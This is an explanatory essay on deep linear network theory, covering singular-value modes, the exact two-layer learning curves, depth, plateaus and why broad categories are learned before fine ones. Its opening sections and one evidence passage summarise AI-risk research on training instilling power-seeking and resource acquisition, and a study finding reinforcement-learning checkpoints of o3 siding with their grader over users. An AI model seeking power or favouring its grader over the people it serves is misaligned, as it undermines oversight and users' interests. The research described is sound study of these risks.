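# Why networks learn broadly shared structure first: deep linear network theory and how far it carries

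## Networks, gradient descent and singular values

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, a large set of numbers, and it picks up some patterns in its training data long before others. Deep linear networks are simplified networks for which researchers can solve the equations of training exactly. In these networks, patterns that run through many training examples usually appear before patterns specific to a few. This result bears on whether training will instil a behavior earlier and more strongly if it helps on many training tasks than if it helps on only one.

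People concerned with AI risk are interested in whether networks learn broadly shared structure first because some tendencies could help on many tasks even though nobody wanted them on any. The usual example is gathering resources. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) start from the rule of thumb that, all else equal, a system is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They compare this to human evolution, which produced a desire for social approval because approval correlated with genetic fitness.

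Instrumental convergence, a related but different and older argument, holds that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so a capable planner with nearly any goal would pursue them. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarizes this as the "standard model" of instrumental goals, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) develops a mathematical version for agents that already act optimally. The argument concerns what is useful to an agent that has a goal, whereas the question about training is what repeated small adjustments put into a system. The result might involve no planning at all. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that training can leave models with power-seeking tendencies that serve no further plan. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written jointly with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and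 Redwood Research, complains that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion of why some traits spread in training. In deep linear networks, one can at least calculate what training does.

### The network and its training rule

Take a network that receives the name of an item and has to produce the item's properties. The input is a list of numbers $x$ that identifies the item. A weight matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers that turns one list into another, each new number being a weighted sum of the old ones. The first weight matrix, $W^1$, turns $x$ into an intermediate list $h = W^1x$, the hidden layer. The second turns $h$ into a prediction, $\hat{y} = W^2h$. From end to end,

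$$\hat{y} = W^2W^1x.$$

(Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, count the three lists and call this a three-layer network. Counting the two matrices makes it a two-layer one.)

Networks used in practice apply a nonlinear step between the matrices, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A linear network omits this step, so multiplying $W^2$ by $W^1$ gives a single matrix that computes the same output. The extra layer therefore adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep linear network as linear in its inputs but highly nonlinear in its parameters. In a two-layer network, doubling the input doubles the output, while doubling every weight quadruples it.

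Training needs a measure of failure. For an item with correct properties $y$, the squared error is $\frac{1}{2}\|y-\hat{y}\|^2$: take the difference between the correct and the predicted value of each property, square it, add up the squares and halve the total. Gradient descent works out how the error would respond to a slight change in each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For this network the steps are

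$$\Delta W^1 = \lambda\, W^{2\,T}(y-\hat{y})\,x^T, \qquad \Delta W^2 = \lambda\,(y-\hat{y})\,h^T,$$

where the learning rate $\lambda$ sets the step size and $T$ means swapping rows and columns. Both steps contain the remaining mistake, $y-\hat{y}$, so learning stops when the mistakes do. The step for $W^1$ also contains $W^2$, and the step for $W^2$ contains $W^1$ by way of $h$. Neither matrix can change quickly while the other is close to zero.

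With a small learning rate the weights hardly move during one pass through the data, so one can treat them as constant and add up the steps for all $P$ examples. Since $\hat{y} = W^2W^1x$, the sum of $(y-\hat{y})x^T$ over the examples comes to $P(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2W^1\Sigma^x)$, with

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} y_i x_i^T, \qquad \Sigma^{x} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} x_i x_i^T.$$

Letting the steps shrink toward zero turns the procedure into a pair of differential equations, known as gradient flow:

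$$\tau\frac{dW^1}{dt} = W^{2\,T}\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2W^1\Sigma^x\right), \qquad \tau\frac{dW^2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2W^1\Sigma^x\right)W^{1\,T}.$$

Here $t$ counts passes through the data and $\tau = 1/(P\lambda)$ is a time constant. The equations no longer contain individual examples, only two matrices of averages. Each entry of the input-output correlation matrix, $\Sigma^{yx}$, measures how strongly one property goes with one input. The input correlation matrix, $\Sigma^x$, measures how much the inputs overlap with each other. Two datasets with the same two matrices produce the same training, however much they differ in other respects. This makes the problem solvable, but it also limits a linear network, which cannot respond to any regularity that the two matrices fail to capture.

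### Four items and seven properties

The standard illustration comes from research on how children acquire concepts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, used four items with five properties. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, describe a fuller version in which every item also grows and the plants have roots:

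| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Call this grid $Y$. A person looking at it notices at once that there are two animals and two plants, but neither word appears anywhere in the data. The singular value decomposition is a mathematical procedure that recovers such groupings. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

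$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^T.$$

Each term is a mode. The list $v_\alpha$ gives a weight to every item, the list $u_\alpha$ gives a weight to every property, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the link between the two lists. As vectors, the lists all have length one. The $v$'s are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $u$'s, so the modes don't overlap.

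For a dataset this small, hand calculation is enough. Count the properties that each pair of items has in common. Every item has three properties, so it shares three with itself. Two animals share two (growing and moving), two plants share two (growing and having roots), and an animal and a plant share only growing. In the order canary, salmon, oak, rose:

$$Y^TY = \begin{pmatrix} 3&2&1&1\\ 2&3&1&1\\ 1&1&3&2\\ 1&1&2&3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

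The item weights $v_\alpha$ are the eigenvectors of this overlap matrix, which are the lists that the matrix only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. The list $(1,1,1,1)$ has eigenvalue 7 because every row of the matrix adds up to 7. For $(1,1,-1,-1)$, the first row gives $3+2-1-1=3$ and the other rows give 3 or $-3$, matching the signs in the list, so the eigenvalue is 3. The lists $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ each have eigenvalue 1.

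Turning eigenvalues into singular values requires a choice of scale for the inputs. The simplest input is a one-hot list, with a 1 in the item's own position and 0 elsewhere, and for four items this makes $\Sigma^x$ one quarter of the identity matrix. Doubling every input gives $\Sigma^x$ exactly equal to the identity, i.e. unit covariance, which is the case that the theory handles most easily. Then $\Sigma^{yx} = Y/2$, and each singular value is half the square root of an eigenvalue. (Without the doubling, all four would be half as large, in the same order.)

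| Mode | Item weights, up to scale | Properties it links to those items | Eigenvalue | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | all four equal | grows most of all; every other property weakly | 7 | 1.32 |
| Animal versus plant | canary and salmon +, oak and rose − | moves +, has roots −; flies and swims weakly +, bark and petals weakly − | 3 | 0.87 |
| Bird versus fish | canary +, salmon − | flies +, swims − | 1 | 0.50 |
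| Tree versus flower | oak +, rose − | has bark +, has petals − | 1 | 0.50 |

The network's answer for the canary can be built up one mode at a time. A network that has learned only the living-thing mode gives the same answer for every item, the average of all four: 1 for "grows", 0.5 each for "moves" and "has roots", and 0.25 each for "flies", "swims", "has bark" and "has petals". Adding the animal-versus-plant mode raises "moves" to 1, lowers "has roots", "has bark" and "has petals" to 0, and raises "flies" and "swims" to 0.5, so the answer fits an animal but doesn't distinguish a bird from a fish. The bird-versus-fish mode raises "flies" to 1 and lowers "swims" to 0. The tree-versus-flower mode doesn't change the answer for the canary.

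Each eigenvalue is also the amount of squared error that a network removes by learning the corresponding mode. The grid contains twelve 1s, so a network that always outputs zero has a total squared error of 12, before halving. Learning the living-thing mode removes 7 of that, the animal-versus-plant mode removes 3, and the last two modes remove 1 each. The exact solution shows that a mode's singular value also governs how soon a linear network learns it.

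Reading modes as concepts requires caution. The two weakest modes have equal singular values, so the decomposition is not unique. The lists $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$ would work equally well in place of the pair in the table, and the first groups the canary with the oak. "Bird versus fish" is therefore the most readable choice, but not the only one consistent with the data. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes the same ambiguity in an eight-item hierarchy.

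The other caution, which matters more for the question about behavior, is that a singular value measures a mode's strength, whereas structure is shared when many examples or tasks contribute to the mode. A pattern found in one example can have a larger singular value than a pattern found in all of them if it is large enough. Strength and sharing coincide here because every property is coded as 0 or 1. If the rose's petals were coded as 10 instead of 1, the strongest mode would have a singular value of about 5 and would concern almost only the rose.

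### From correct answers to rewards

The network above learns from correct answers $y$, but in reinforcement learning there are none. The model tries something, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The model's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and policy-gradient methods adjust that rule in proportion to the reward that followed each action. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for one such method, GRPO, which compares each attempt's score with the scores of a group of attempts. Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts, and those attempts score on average $\bar{A}$ above the group mean. Each round of training strengthens the behavior in proportion to $\pi\bar{A}$, how common it is multiplied by how much it helps.

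That looks something like a singular value, which also grows with the number of items a pattern covers and with its size in each. But the resemblance is loose. A linear network trains on a fixed table, while a reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, and training cannot reward a behavior that the model never tries. Whether the mathematics of squared error carries over to reward is therefore a separate question.

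### What different kinds of evidence can establish

An exact solution holds for every dataset and network that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has tried, and it identifies the quantity that determines the outcome. It guarantees nothing when those assumptions fail. The assumptions for the two-layer network include no nonlinearity, very small steps, inputs with unit covariance, and starting weights that already line up with the modes. No large language model meets them all. Simon and colleagues make a more modest case for studying solvable cases, which is that they help researchers find out which phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks.

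Simulations can show how much of a result holds when an assumption is dropped. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) ran simulations with 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a five-level family tree. They compared the formula's learning curves with those of a linear network that started from small random weights and those of a network with a nonlinear step. The formula approximated both networks reasonably well, but they warned that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem. These simulations are evidence about other cases only to the extent that those cases are similar.

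A controlled experiment changes one factor and holds the rest constant, which makes it the best tool for questions of cause. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) starts with a simulation and then tests the same equation on small language models. The simulated policy is a table of action probabilities. Reward depends on a hidden quality of each action, and a separate trait has no effect on reward but can correlate with that quality. All runs use the same reward function and differ only in the correlation and the trait's initial frequency. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Such tests can show that a mechanism operates, but they are weaker evidence of how much it matters in a far larger model, where many other pressures act at the same time.

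Establishing that a tendency is present in a system people use requires measuring large models themselves. Its cause is much harder to identify, because so much changes at once during training. Even getting access to the right model is difficult. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports tests on four saved copies of OpenAI's o3, from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The researchers taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else, then checked which it sided with. Later copies sided more with the grader. However, that run had no safety training, so the copies are closely related to the o3 that OpenAI released but are not the same model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from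 before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the mismatch.

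## The exact solution for a two-layer linear network

With unit input covariance, the training equations for the two weight matrices become

$$\tau\frac{dW^1}{dt} = W^{2\,T}\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2W^1\right), \qquad \tau\frac{dW^2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W^2W^1\right)W^{1\,T}.$$

These equations are hard to solve in this form because almost every weight affects the growth of almost every other. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues found a set of starting weights for which the equations split into separate problems, one per mode. The derivation below uses the notation of their 2019 paper.

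### From two matrices to one equation per mode

The sum of modes can also be written as a product of matrices, $\Sigma^{yx} = USV^T$. The columns of $U$ are the lists $u_\alpha$, the columns of $V$ are the lists $v_\alpha$, and $S$ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The trick is to describe the weights in terms of modes instead of individual inputs and outputs:

$$W^1 = R\,\overline{W}^1V^T, \qquad W^2 = U\,\overline{W}^2R^T.$$

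$R$ is any rotation of the hidden layer. It makes no difference to the output, since $R^TR$ is the identity and drops out when the two matrices multiply. $U$ and $V$ drop out of the training equations for the same reason, which leaves

$$\tau\frac{d\overline{W}^1}{dt} = \overline{W}^{2\,T}\left(S - \overline{W}^2\overline{W}^1\right), \qquad \tau\frac{d\overline{W}^2}{dt} = \left(S - \overline{W}^2\overline{W}^1\right)\overline{W}^{1\,T}.$$

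Now suppose that $\overline{W}^1$ and $\overline{W}^2$ start out diagonal, like $S$. Such weights are aligned with the data: the first matrix sends each $v_\alpha$ to its own direction in the hidden layer, and the second sends that direction to the matching $u_\alpha$ and nowhere else. Products of diagonal matrices are diagonal, so the matrices stay diagonal for the whole of training and the modes never interact. Each mode comes down to two numbers, its weight $c$ in the first layer and its weight $d$ in the second:

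$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd).$$

The product $cd$ is the mode strength $a$, which measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and $s - cd$ is how much it has left to learn.

These two equations have a useful property. The derivative of $c^2 - d^2$ is proportional to $2cd(s-cd) - 2dc(s-cd)$, which is zero, so $c^2 - d^2$ never changes. If the layers start balanced, with $c = d$, they stay balanced. The product rule gives $\tau\,da/dt = (c^2 + d^2)(s - a)$, and with balanced layers $c^2$ and $d^2$ both equal $a$. The result is the mode equation:

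$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

Undoing the change of variables gives $W^2W^1 = \sum_\alpha a_\alpha(t)\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^T$. At every moment of training, the network computes a sum of the data's modes, each at the strength $a_\alpha(t)$ it has reached so far.

### The learning curve

To solve the mode equation, put everything containing $a$ on one side and integrate from the starting strength $a_0$:

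$$t = \frac{\tau}{2}\int_{a_0}^{a}\frac{da'}{a'(s-a')} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{a\,(s-a_0)}{a_0\,(s-a)}.$$

Solving for $a$ gives the whole course of learning:

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

The curve is S-shaped. While $a$ is small, $s - a$ is close to $s$, and the mode grows exponentially at the rate $2s/\tau$. This works like compound interest, with the singular value setting the interest rate. Growth is fastest at half strength, and then the remaining gap shrinks exponentially at the same rate. Setting $a = s/2$ gives the half-learning time:

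$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

The singular value affects the wait much more than the starting strength does, because $a_0$ appears only inside the logarithm. Doubling $s$ nearly halves the wait, whereas halving $a_0$ adds only about $0.35\,\tau/s$.

For the four items and seven properties, with every mode starting at $a_0 = 0.001$, the formula gives these times (the last column is for a network with a single weight matrix):

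| Mode | Singular value | Half learned, two layers | From 10% to 90%, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 1.32 | 2.7τ | 1.9τ to 3.5τ | 0.69τ |
| Animal versus plant | 0.87 | 3.9τ | 2.6τ to 5.2τ | 0.69τ |
| Bird versus fish, tree versus flower | 0.50 | 6.2τ | 4.0τ to 8.4τ | 0.69τ |

With four examples and a learning rate of 0.01, $\tau$ is 25 passes through the data, so the living-thing mode reaches half strength after about 68 passes and the weakest modes after about 155. The stages overlap. At $3\tau$ the network has learned 68% of the living-thing mode, 17% of the animal-versus-plant mode and 4% of each of the other two.

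In 2019 Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a rescaled version of this dataset, using a network with 16 hidden units and small random starting weights that were not aligned with the modes in advance. The formula accurately described the network's learning curves.

### Why depth makes the difference

A one-layer network has a single matrix $W^s$ between input and output. Its training equation is $\tau\,dW^s/dt = \Sigma^{yx} - W^s$, so the strength $b$ of each mode follows

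$$\tau\frac{db}{dt} = s - b, \qquad b(t) = s\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

when it starts from zero. Every mode reaches half strength at $\tau\ln 2$, or $0.69\tau$. A strong mode does grow faster in absolute terms, but it has proportionally further to go, and the two effects cancel exactly.

In the two-layer network, each layer's gradient is the error signal scaled by the other layer's weight. At $a_0 = 0.001$ both weights are about 0.03, so both gradients start small. As one weight grows, it increases the other's gradient, so the other weight grows faster and in turn increases the first's gradient.

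Dividing one mode equation by the other shows that, with the same amount left to learn, the two-layer network learns at $2a$ times the speed of the one-layer network, which is one five-hundredth of the speed at the start. Because the two-layer network's speed also depends on how much of the mode it has already learned, small early leads compound, and the modes with larger singular values get ahead. Early leads don't compound in the one-layer network. Both networks end up computing the same function, and the one-layer network gets there sooner, but only the two-layer network learns the modes in sequence.

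### Plateaus and sudden drops

If all the weights were exactly zero, both gradients would be zero too and training would never begin. This point is a saddle, because the loss would fall if the weights of any mode moved away from zero together. A network with small starting weights begins close to this saddle and takes a long time to leave.

Smaller starting weights delay the learning of each mode but don't slow it once it is under way. A mode takes $2.2\,\tau/s$ to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength, wherever it started. If $a_0$ is one millionth instead of one thousandth, the half-learning times for the four items become $5.3\tau$, $7.9\tau$ and $13.1\tau$, and each stage is 90% complete before the next reaches 10%. The total squared error stays near 12 at first, falls to around 5 as the network learns the living-thing mode, then falls to around 2 and finally approaches zero, slowing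 down between these drops. Smaller starting weights make these plateaus flatter. Saxe and colleagues showed that as the starting weights approach zero, the rise in a mode's strength takes up a vanishing share of the total training time; in a one-layer network, the rise takes up essentially all of that time.

Each later plateau, like the first, occurs because the network is near a saddle, but now some modes are at full strength while the rest are still close to zero. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in a six-layer linear network, which learned the five singular values of its target in descending order, with plateaus in the loss along the way. Training can't get stuck at these saddles permanently. As Saxe and colleagues noted in 2013, drawing on earlier work, a two-layer linear network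 has no bad local minima, only saddles and the best solution it can represent.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) defines learning stages as separate when one mode is nearly complete before the next has changed much. It proves that in a two-layer network, this requires an exponentially small starting strength when the singular values are close together. In the four-item example, the living-thing mode reaches 90% before the animal-versus-plant mode reaches 10% only if $a_0$ is below about 0.00001. So a two-layer network with moderately small initial weights will learn strong modes earlier, but its loss curve may not have distinct steps.

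### What more layers change

For a chain of $L$ weight matrices, with aligned weights and the same starting weight for a given mode in every layer, the mode equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = L\,a^{2-2/L}(s-a).$$

Setting $L = 1$ gives the one-layer equation, and $L = 2$ gives the two-layer one. As $L$ rises, the power $2 - 2/L$ rises toward 2, which slows weak modes further relative to strong ones. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) found the same power in a different problem, where a linear network fills in the missing entries of a matrix.

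The largest change comes with the third layer. From $a_0 = 0.001$, a three-layer network half-learns the modes of the four-item dataset at about $7.0\tau$, $10.5\tau$ and $17.8\tau$. The stages no longer overlap as they did with two layers. The living-thing mode is 90% complete at $7.5\tau$, and the animal-versus-plant mode doesn't reach 10% until $9.1\tau$. These two modes separate for any $a_0$ below about 0.004, compared with 0.00001 for two layers. Those thresholds correspond to starting weights of about 0.16 in each of three layers and 0.003 in each of two. They illustrate the theorem by Gissin and colleagues that with three or more layers the starting strength need only be polynomially small. This is because the wait near zero grows as a power of $1/a_0$ instead of its logarithm, so $a_0$ doesn't have to be nearly as small for the wait to be much longer than the climb.

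Arora and colleagues give an example where this affects the final solution as well as the timing. They trained linear networks to complete 100-by-100 matrices built from five or ten modes. When trained on few of the entries, networks with three or four layers reconstructed the rest much more accurately than networks with two. Many matrices fit a handful of entries, and the deeper networks tended to converge to ones with few modes.

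Very deep networks take longer to start learning when their initial weights are tiny. But Saxe and colleagues calculated in 2013 that, with the best learning rate for each depth, even an infinitely deep linear network is slower than a shallow one by only a finite amount. When they trained linear networks with up to about a hundred layers to classify handwritten digits, the number of training steps needed leveled off as depth increased.

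### Which assumptions carry the result

Some of the assumptions only make the equations solvable. Relaxing them changes the formula, but the network still learns strong modes before weak ones. Other assumptions produce that order.

| Assumption | What it does in the derivation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At least two layers | Supplies the factor $a$ in $2a(s-a)$ | Carries the order |
| Small starting weights | Give different growth rates time to matter | Carries the order |
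| Plain gradient descent | Makes early growth proportional to $s$ | Carries the order |
| Balanced layers | Turns $c^2+d^2$ into $2a$ | Exact balance is a convenience; rough balance carries the order |
| Unit input covariance | Removes $\Sigma^x$ from the equations | Convenience if the inputs vary along the same directions as the modes; otherwise it can matter |
| Aligned starting weights | Keep the modes from interacting | Convenience |
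| Very small steps, averaged over all the data | Turn training into a differential equation | Convenience |
| Squared error | Makes the remaining gap $s-a$ | Convenience |
| A wide enough hidden layer, no penalty on large weights | Let every mode reach its full $s$ | Convenience for the order, but necessary for the endpoint |
| No nonlinearity | Keeps the modes fixed throughout training | Necessary for the exact solution; whether the order survives without it is a separate question |

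The role of balance follows from the equations above. Call the constant difference $k = c^2 - d^2$. Then $c^2 + d^2 = \sqrt{k^2 + 4a^2}$, and without assuming balance the mode equation is

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{k^2 + 4a^2}\,(s - a).$$

If $k$ is tiny, this reduces to the familiar equation. If $k$ is the same for every mode and much larger than $a$ throughout training, the square root is nearly constant and the network learns all its modes at the same time, as a one-layer network does. Large weights in one layer are enough to cause this, even if the other layer starts at zero. When all the weights start small, $k$ is small too, so small random weights usually meet the condition without any tuning.

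An exact solution does not always require alignment with the data. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces two families of exact solutions. Fukumizu published the older one in 1998, and it requires balanced layers but not alignment. *From Lazy to Rich* extends that family to layers whose weights differ in scale by a set amount, but still requires unit covariance. When small random weights do mix the modes, the mixing tends to fade. In the 2013 analysis by Saxe and colleagues, the first-layer weights for one mode and the second-layer weights for another push each other apart until they are perpendicular, which delays learning somewhat.

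The assumption of small steps is also a convenience, provided that the steps really are small. The 2019 condition is that the learning rate stays far below $1/(s_1P)$, where $s_1$ is the largest singular value, so stronger structure or more examples calls for smaller steps. Real training also estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Corlouer and colleagues found that this noise slows the learning of each mode but keeps the order, including in experiments without exact alignment or balance. Simon and colleagues reviewed a wider range of simple networks and count strong batch noise among the factors that reinforce the preference for strong modes. As for the assumption of squared error, Gissin and colleagues also observed stage-by-stage learning in linear networks that they trained to sort inputs into two classes.

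The mode equation changes when the inputs do not have unit covariance. The 2013 paper covers the case where the inputs vary along the same directions $v_\alpha$ as the modes, but by different amounts. If the variance along a given direction is $\kappa$, the equation for that mode becomes $\tau\,da/dt = 2a(s - \kappa a)$. Early growth still depends on $s$ alone, but the final strength is now $s/\kappa$, so the mode that the network learns first may not end up the largest. A one-layer network also no longer learns every mode at the same rate, because $\kappa$ sets how fast each mode approaches its final value. If the inputs vary along other directions, the modes interact and the simple formula no longer applies. Exact unit covariance is also rare in practice. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, point out that a finite random sample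 will generally lack it even when the source of the data has it. Their theory handles such samples, as well as random starting weights that are not small, but it replaces the single formula with a larger system of equations that depends on the network's width and the amount of data.

The training rule is the assumption most easily overlooked. Muon is an optimizer that the developers of some large language models, including DeepSeek-V4, have adopted because it trains quickly. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyze a simplified version that sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to 1, which removes the advantage of strong modes. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, every mode then grows at the same speed and is complete after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. Weak modes finish first because they have less far to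 go. The data and the network are the same as before, so the order must also depend on the training rule.

### Learned earlier and learned more strongly

If the solution's assumptions hold, strong modes are learned first. Whether they are also learned more strongly depends on when training stops.

With unlimited training, every mode reaches its full singular value. The living-thing mode ends at 1.32 and the bird-versus-fish mode at 0.50. The ratio between them, about 2.6, comes from the data. A one-layer network learns both modes at the same time and ends with the same ratio, so learning a mode first doesn't make it stronger in the end.

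If training stops early, when a mode is learned does affect its strength. At $3\tau$ the two-layer network has the living-thing mode at 0.90 and the bird-versus-fish mode at 0.019, a ratio of about 46, which falls to 2.7 by $10\tau$. The one-layer network, starting from zero, has a ratio of 2.6 throughout training. Stopping the two-layer network early therefore exaggerates strong modes well beyond their relative strength in the data, and the exaggeration disappears as training continues.

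Two departures from the assumptions can make the difference permanent. One is a hidden layer that is too narrow. A network with $N$ hidden units can hold at most $N$ modes, and Saxe and colleagues noted in 2013 that the only stable outcome is the one with the $N$ strongest. In the four-item dataset, a network with two hidden units would learn to tell animals from plants but never a bird from a fish.

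The other is a penalty on large weights, which is common in practice. Adding $\frac{\beta}{2}(c^2 + d^2)$ to the loss for each mode changes the balanced equation to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - \beta - a).$$

Each mode now ends at $s - \beta$, or at zero if its singular value is below $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.6$, the living-thing mode would end at 0.72, the animal-versus-plant mode at 0.27, and the two finer distinctions at zero, however long the network trained. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) studies this effect in linear networks with one or more hidden layers and likewise finds that, for a given penalty, only some modes are nonzero at the minimum of the loss. The penalty also lowers the early growth rate from $2s/\tau$ to $2(s-\beta)/\tau$, which slows weak modes proportionally more than strong ones.

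## Why broad categories come before fine ones in hierarchical data

The mode equation orders the learning of modes by singular value and has no term for how many items a mode covers. Shared structure is therefore learned first only if sharing gives a mode a larger singular value, which depends on the data.

### How sharing adds to strength

Take $P$ items whose inputs don't overlap, scaled to unit covariance, so that $\Sigma^{yx} = Y/\sqrt{P}$. Suppose that a property has size $m$ in $n$ of the items and is zero in the rest. On its own it forms a mode with singular value

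$$s = m\sqrt{\frac{n}{P}}.$$

Doubling the size of the property doubles the strength of the mode, but doubling the number of items that have it raises the strength by only 41%. For 100 items and a starting strength of 0.001:

| Property | Singular value | Half learned |
|---|---|---|
| Size 1, in all 100 items | 1.0 | 3.5τ |
| Size 1, in one item | 0.1 | 23τ |
| Size 20, in one item | 2.0 | 1.9τ |

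The universal property is ten times as strong as the unique property of the same size, and the network learns it much sooner. But it loses to a unique property of size 20, and would tie with one of size 10. (If the universal property and the size-20 property are in the same dataset, their item weights overlap a little, but this changes the singular values by less than 1%.)

Properties that occur in the same items also combine into a single, stronger mode. If $k$ properties of size 1 all occur in the same $n$ items, the mode has singular value $\sqrt{kn/P}$. An item with 100 unique properties therefore produces a mode as strong as one property shared by 100 items.

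### The branching-tree model

The canary, salmon, oak and rose have hand-picked properties, so the strength of their broad modes could be an accident of that choice. To get a more general result, Saxe and colleagues analyzed data from a random process that resembles evolution. The items sit at the tips of a family tree. For each property, a coin flip sets the value at the root to +1 or −1. The value then passes down the tree, with a small probability $\epsilon$ of changing sign on each branch, and each item takes the value that reaches its tip. The process repeats independently for many properties.

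Items with a recent common ancestor are similar because few branches separate them. If the ancestor is $d$ branches above both items, the product of their values, averaged over many properties, is $(1-2\epsilon)^{2d}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this average is 0.64 for siblings, 0.41 for cousins and 0.26 for second cousins.

The singular values follow from these similarities. Each split in the tree has a mode that contrasts the items on one side with those on the other. To find its eigenvalue, pick any item below the split, add up its similarities to everything on its own side (including itself), and subtract its similarities to everything on the other side. The singular value is proportional to the square root of the result. For eight items and three rounds of two-way splits:

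| Mode | Number of modes | Eigenvalue | Relative singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items alike | 1 | 3.51 | 1.87 |
| First split, four items against four | 1 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Second split, two against two | 2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Third split, one against one | 4 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The first split is about twice as strong as the third, so the network learns it in roughly half the time. Saxe and colleagues proved that the singular values decrease with each level down the tree in every tree of this kind with regular branching. When each node has many branches, the learning time grows roughly as the square root of the number of nodes at a level, and therefore exponentially with depth.

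The proof shows that a deep linear network must learn broad distinctions first if its data come from such a tree. Many real datasets don't resemble one, so this has to be checked for each dataset. Some properties, such as male and female in a family tree, don't follow the branches. Saxe and colleagues also worked out the modes for items arranged in a ring, where neighbors have similar properties. The strong modes vary slowly around the ring and the weak ones vary quickly, so "broad" here means smooth rather than high in a hierarchy.

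Even in tree-structured data, the groupings depend on the whole dataset. Saxe and colleagues added one property, such as being brightly colored, to the canary and the rose. The two broadest modes stayed much the same, but the bird-versus-fish and tree-versus-flower modes were replaced by one that pairs the canary with the rose and another that pairs the canary with the oak. The salmon changed groups even though its own properties had not changed.

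### Progressive differentiation

The same order appears inside the network. With small, balanced starting weights, the position of item $i$ in the hidden layer along mode $\alpha$ is

$$h_i^\alpha = \sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\,v_i^\alpha,$$

up to a rotation that affects all items alike. At the start every $a_\alpha$ is close to zero and all the items sit almost on top of each other. The living-thing mode moves them together without separating them. The animal-versus-plant mode then pulls the canary and salmon away from the oak and rose, and the finer modes separate the individual items. In the four-item example, at $4\tau$ the canary is 2.3 times as far from the oak as from the salmon. By the end of training it is only 1.17 times as far. This sequence is progressive differentiation.

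Psychologists had seen broad categories emerge first in nonlinear networks years earlier. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) trained a network designed by David Rumelhart on four plants and four animals. Its input was an item and a type of question, such as what a canary *can* do or what it *has*, and each unit squashed its total input into a value between 0 and 1. After 50 passes through the data, the internal representations of the items had no meaningful grouping. After 100 passes, the plants had separated from the animals, though the oak was still grouped with the rose. After 150, the network had separated birds from fish and trees from flowers.

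Saxe and colleagues put a map of these changing representations beside one they derived from the tree model and the exact solution. The two maps look very similar. However, this is a comparison by eye between networks with different architectures and training data, so it is better evidence for the order of the stages than for their timing.

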